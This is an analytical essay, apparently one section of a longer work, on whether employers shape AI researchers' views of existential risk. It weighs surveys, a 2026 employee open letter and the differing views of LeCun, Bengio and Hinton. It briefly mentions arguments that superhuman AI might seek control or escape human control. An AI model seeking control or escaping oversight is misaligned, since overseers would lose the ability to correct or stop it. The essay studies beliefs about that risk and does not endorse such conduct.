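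The gap between industry researchers and academics probably isn't a real pattern. The percentages Field gives for each occupation fit a total of 86 people, of whom only 14 would be industry researchers. If one of those 14 had answered "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree" on whether the risks are overstated, the industry average would have fallen to 3.29 and the gap would have almost disappeared.

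The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much too large to dismiss this way, even though there were fewer than ten safety researchers. Most of them came from an AI safety fellowship, and people who think the danger is overstated don't usually apply for one. Selection can therefore explain the gap without any influence from the job.

Both surveys had low response rates, and a recent example shows how much self-selection can matter. At a Harvard event on AI existential risk, the audience answered a question adapted from the one Grace and colleagues had used. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend such an event are unusually worried about extinction. A similar bias among survey respondents would distort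 the comparison between industry and academia only if it was stronger in one group than in the other, and nobody knows whether it was.

Academics also differ by discipline. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted 74 Swedish articles about AI by who wrote them. Academics wrote many of the articles about long-term risk, but computer scientists wrote none of them, even though computer science was the most common discipline among the academic authors. The sample is small, but corporate employment can't explain this difference, since all of these academics worked in academia.

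No survey has yet isolated the effect of an employer on researchers' views of existential risk. That would require surveying the same researchers before and after they changed jobs, or at least comparing corporate and non-corporate researchers with similar seniority, specialties and earlier opinions. The existing surveys make a very large average effect unlikely in 2023 and 2024, but they can't rule out a modest one. They also provide little evidence about a handful of chief scientists.

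### The employees' letter of July 2026

Surveys record what people say in private, but on 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies made a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that work.

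The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day and more than 1,300 by 4 August, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind.

Most of the signers from AI companies risked less by signing this statement than it seems. It appears to go against their interests, because their shares would lose value if governments held back their companies. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that company scientists can't speak about losing control of AI.

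The signatories wanted the option of a pause but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause". Any slowdown would also apply to their employers' competitors, and a joint slowdown can save rival laboratories money. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", so an OpenAI researcher who signed was agreeing with him.

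The share of each company's staff who signed the open letter roughly followed the company's public position. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quoted a count by Andrew Trask that put it at 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google. The Google figure is probably too high, because it seems to divide signatories from the whole company by the staff of DeepMind alone.

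Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign the letter as Google's. Incentives could explain the difference, since Anthropic's chief executive had signed and the company's reputation rests on caution. Selection could explain it equally well, because worried engineers have good reason to choose Anthropic. Employees may also have passed the letter around more in some offices than others. Because the comparison is between companies, it can't show whether working for a company at all makes a researcher more or less worried.

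A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first evening shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, had withheld their names. They did so even though the request was fairly mild and two of the largest employers supported it. We don't know why, but fear of trouble at work is an obvious possible reason. If that was the reason, some people censor themselves even when their company officially shares their concern.

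Meta offers a better test because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was publicly arguing the other side that day. He complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as presenting widely available AI as protection against control by a few companies and governments. Yet 62 Meta employees had signed by that evening, including Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist for the company's new AI laboratory, and Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research.

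Less than a year after LeCun announced his departure from Meta, Zhao, a chief scientist there, publicly warned about losing control of AI on the same day that the chief executive mocked such warnings. Meta evidently did not require its chief scientist to be reassuring in 2026. It might have been less tolerant in 2023, when its plans depended more on open models. Zhao was also in a strong position, because Meta had spent heavily to recruit people like him.

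A few signatories' comments come even closer to statements against interest. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was "contributing to AI race dynamics" that make existential risks more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than people "an insane and suicidal thing to do" when nobody knows how to control them. Others were much more reserved. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought that pacing AI carelessly could do more harm than good. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the alarm that September, had also signed in July, a far smaller sacrifice than resigning.

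Critics of the letter questioned the signatories' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that "they could just stop". That is a fair challenge to Amodei, who runs a company, but a data engineer at Meta who stopped would only lose a salary. Others suspected large companies of trying to keep out competitors. A junior employee would gain from that only through shares, and signing the letter seems an unlikely way to try to raise their price.

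Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, by contrast thought the wording was too soft. He objected in particular that a letter about a technology that might destroy civilization opened with a promise of "a dramatically better future". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Mowshowitz defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures. Because of that vagueness, a signature is evidence that the signatory worries about losing control, but not of how likely they think a permanent loss would be.

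### Bengio as the nearest comparison

Bengio's career is about as close as a real one comes to LeCun's without Meta. The two worked together at Bell Labs early in their careers, on a neural network that read handwritten checks, and later shared the Turing Award with Hinton. Bengio, who spent decades as a professor in Montreal and never joined one of today's technology giants, became alarmed about existential risk in early 2023.

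In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument that superhuman AI might escape human control, but it did not change how he felt about his work. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away and kept "somehow looking the other way".

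Bengio brushed aside the danger of AI while on a professor's salary, as critics accuse LeCun of doing. He says he did so because accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his life's work, and he thinks most researchers want to see themselves as doing good. He writes that people will brush such thoughts aside or find "comfort in reassuring arguments". He told Time that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

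Bengio describes motivated reasoning that comes from having devoted a career to the technology, so it would affect a researcher at a university as much as one at Meta. A critic who blames Meta for LeCun's skepticism would need to show that working there added to a bias LeCun probably had already.

Bengio's change of mind in 2023 is also hard to attribute to self-interest. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He was then a famous professor with a secure job, and the warning implied that some of his own research had been a mistake. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to develop safer AI, so he now has an organization that depends partly on the danger being real. His change of mind is therefore better evidence than his continued concern since. He asks people on both sides, "including myself of course",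 to look for the emotions behind their certainty.

By his own account, the technology changed his mind. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it did. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had considered the main thing neural networks lacked. He had been working for over two years on a way to add it, so he had reason to think the remaining gap might soon close. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

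Of the three prizewinners, Hinton at Google and Bengio at a university changed their minds within months of each other, while LeCun at Meta did not. Hinton became alarmed while Google was still paying him, so a large company's salary did not prevent it in his case. LeCun's job at Meta could still explain why he differed, but three people are too few to separate its effect from everything else that distinguishes him. Hinton and Bengio also did not change their minds entirely independently, since Bengio credits Hinton with explaining why digital copies of a model can learn so much faster than people.

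Bengio has offered a different reason for the split. He told David Remnick on a WNYC Studios program that experts like "my friend Yann LeCun" disagreed with him and Hinton because the risk was poorly understood and people had not studied the scenarios enough. He has still criticized LeCun for dismissing the risk, in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). If he is right about the cause, experts could still disagree even if they all had the same employer.

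### Other explanations for the disagreement

The most obvious alternative to the incentive explanation is that researchers disagree about the danger because they disagree about what LLMs can become. If so, colleagues with the same employer should disagree about the danger whenever they disagree about LLMs. LeCun and Zhao fit this well. LeCun regards LLMs as a dead end, whereas Zhao helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI before moving to Meta. If Meta's interests explained their views, we would expect them to sound alike.

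If corporate jobs shaped researchers' views, we would also expect people whose companies sell current methods to be more enthusiastic about them. In Field's survey, industry researchers were as doubtful as academics that existing methods could produce AGI, while the small group of safety researchers tended to think those methods could. People who expected less from the technology were generally less afraid of it, though with so few people this is only suggestive.

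Field found a related divide between respondents who thought of AI as a controllable tool and those who thought of it as something more like an agent that would develop drives of its own. The first group was less likely to know the literature on AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term refers to the argument, which Hinton uses, that AI would seek control.

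Field suspects that much skepticism comes from this unfamiliarity, but I doubt it is a major cause. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers, and worried people are more likely to have looked up the term in the first place. Field also gave respondents a short reading chosen at random, either one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article. Their opinions barely changed in either case. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but LeCun has debated Bengio and Russell for years, so he has almost certainly heard the arguments.

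Expected timing may also explain the skepticism. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has less reason to worry now, whoever pays them, and should start to worry if their estimate gets shorter, as Bengio did. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and this belief was correlated with several others about the danger.

In the larger survey, the date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 percent, though it should have risen if timing alone determined their fears. Timing may have more influence on whether researchers speak up about a risk than on how large they think it is. That would fit Bengio's case, since he had accepted for years that the danger deserved some attention, but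 only "in a distant future".

If attachment to a research program shapes scientists' opinions, they should keep those opinions when they change employers but not methods. LeCun did, taking his case for world models from Meta to AMI Labs. But the same kind of attachment made Bengio more worried. He also believed that LLMs lacked something important and that his own research might supply it, and his confidence in that research made the danger seem closer.

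Researchers outside deep learning also disagree about AI risk. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* points out that Judea Pearl, known for his work on probability and causation, is worried about AI, while Melanie Mitchell, whose background is in genetic algorithms, is not. Neither built a career on neural networks, so attachment to that work can't explain their disagreement.

A person's temperament should show in what they say about other subjects. Hinton was already gloomy about politics in 2015, long before he feared AI itself. Bengio told the Associated Press in May 2023 that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" and that he himself was "more on the optimistic side". Yet he also said they were "pretty much aligned" on the danger. Their temperaments may explain why Hinton talks more bleakly about it, but not why both men became alarmed within a few months, since neither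 man's personality had suddenly changed.
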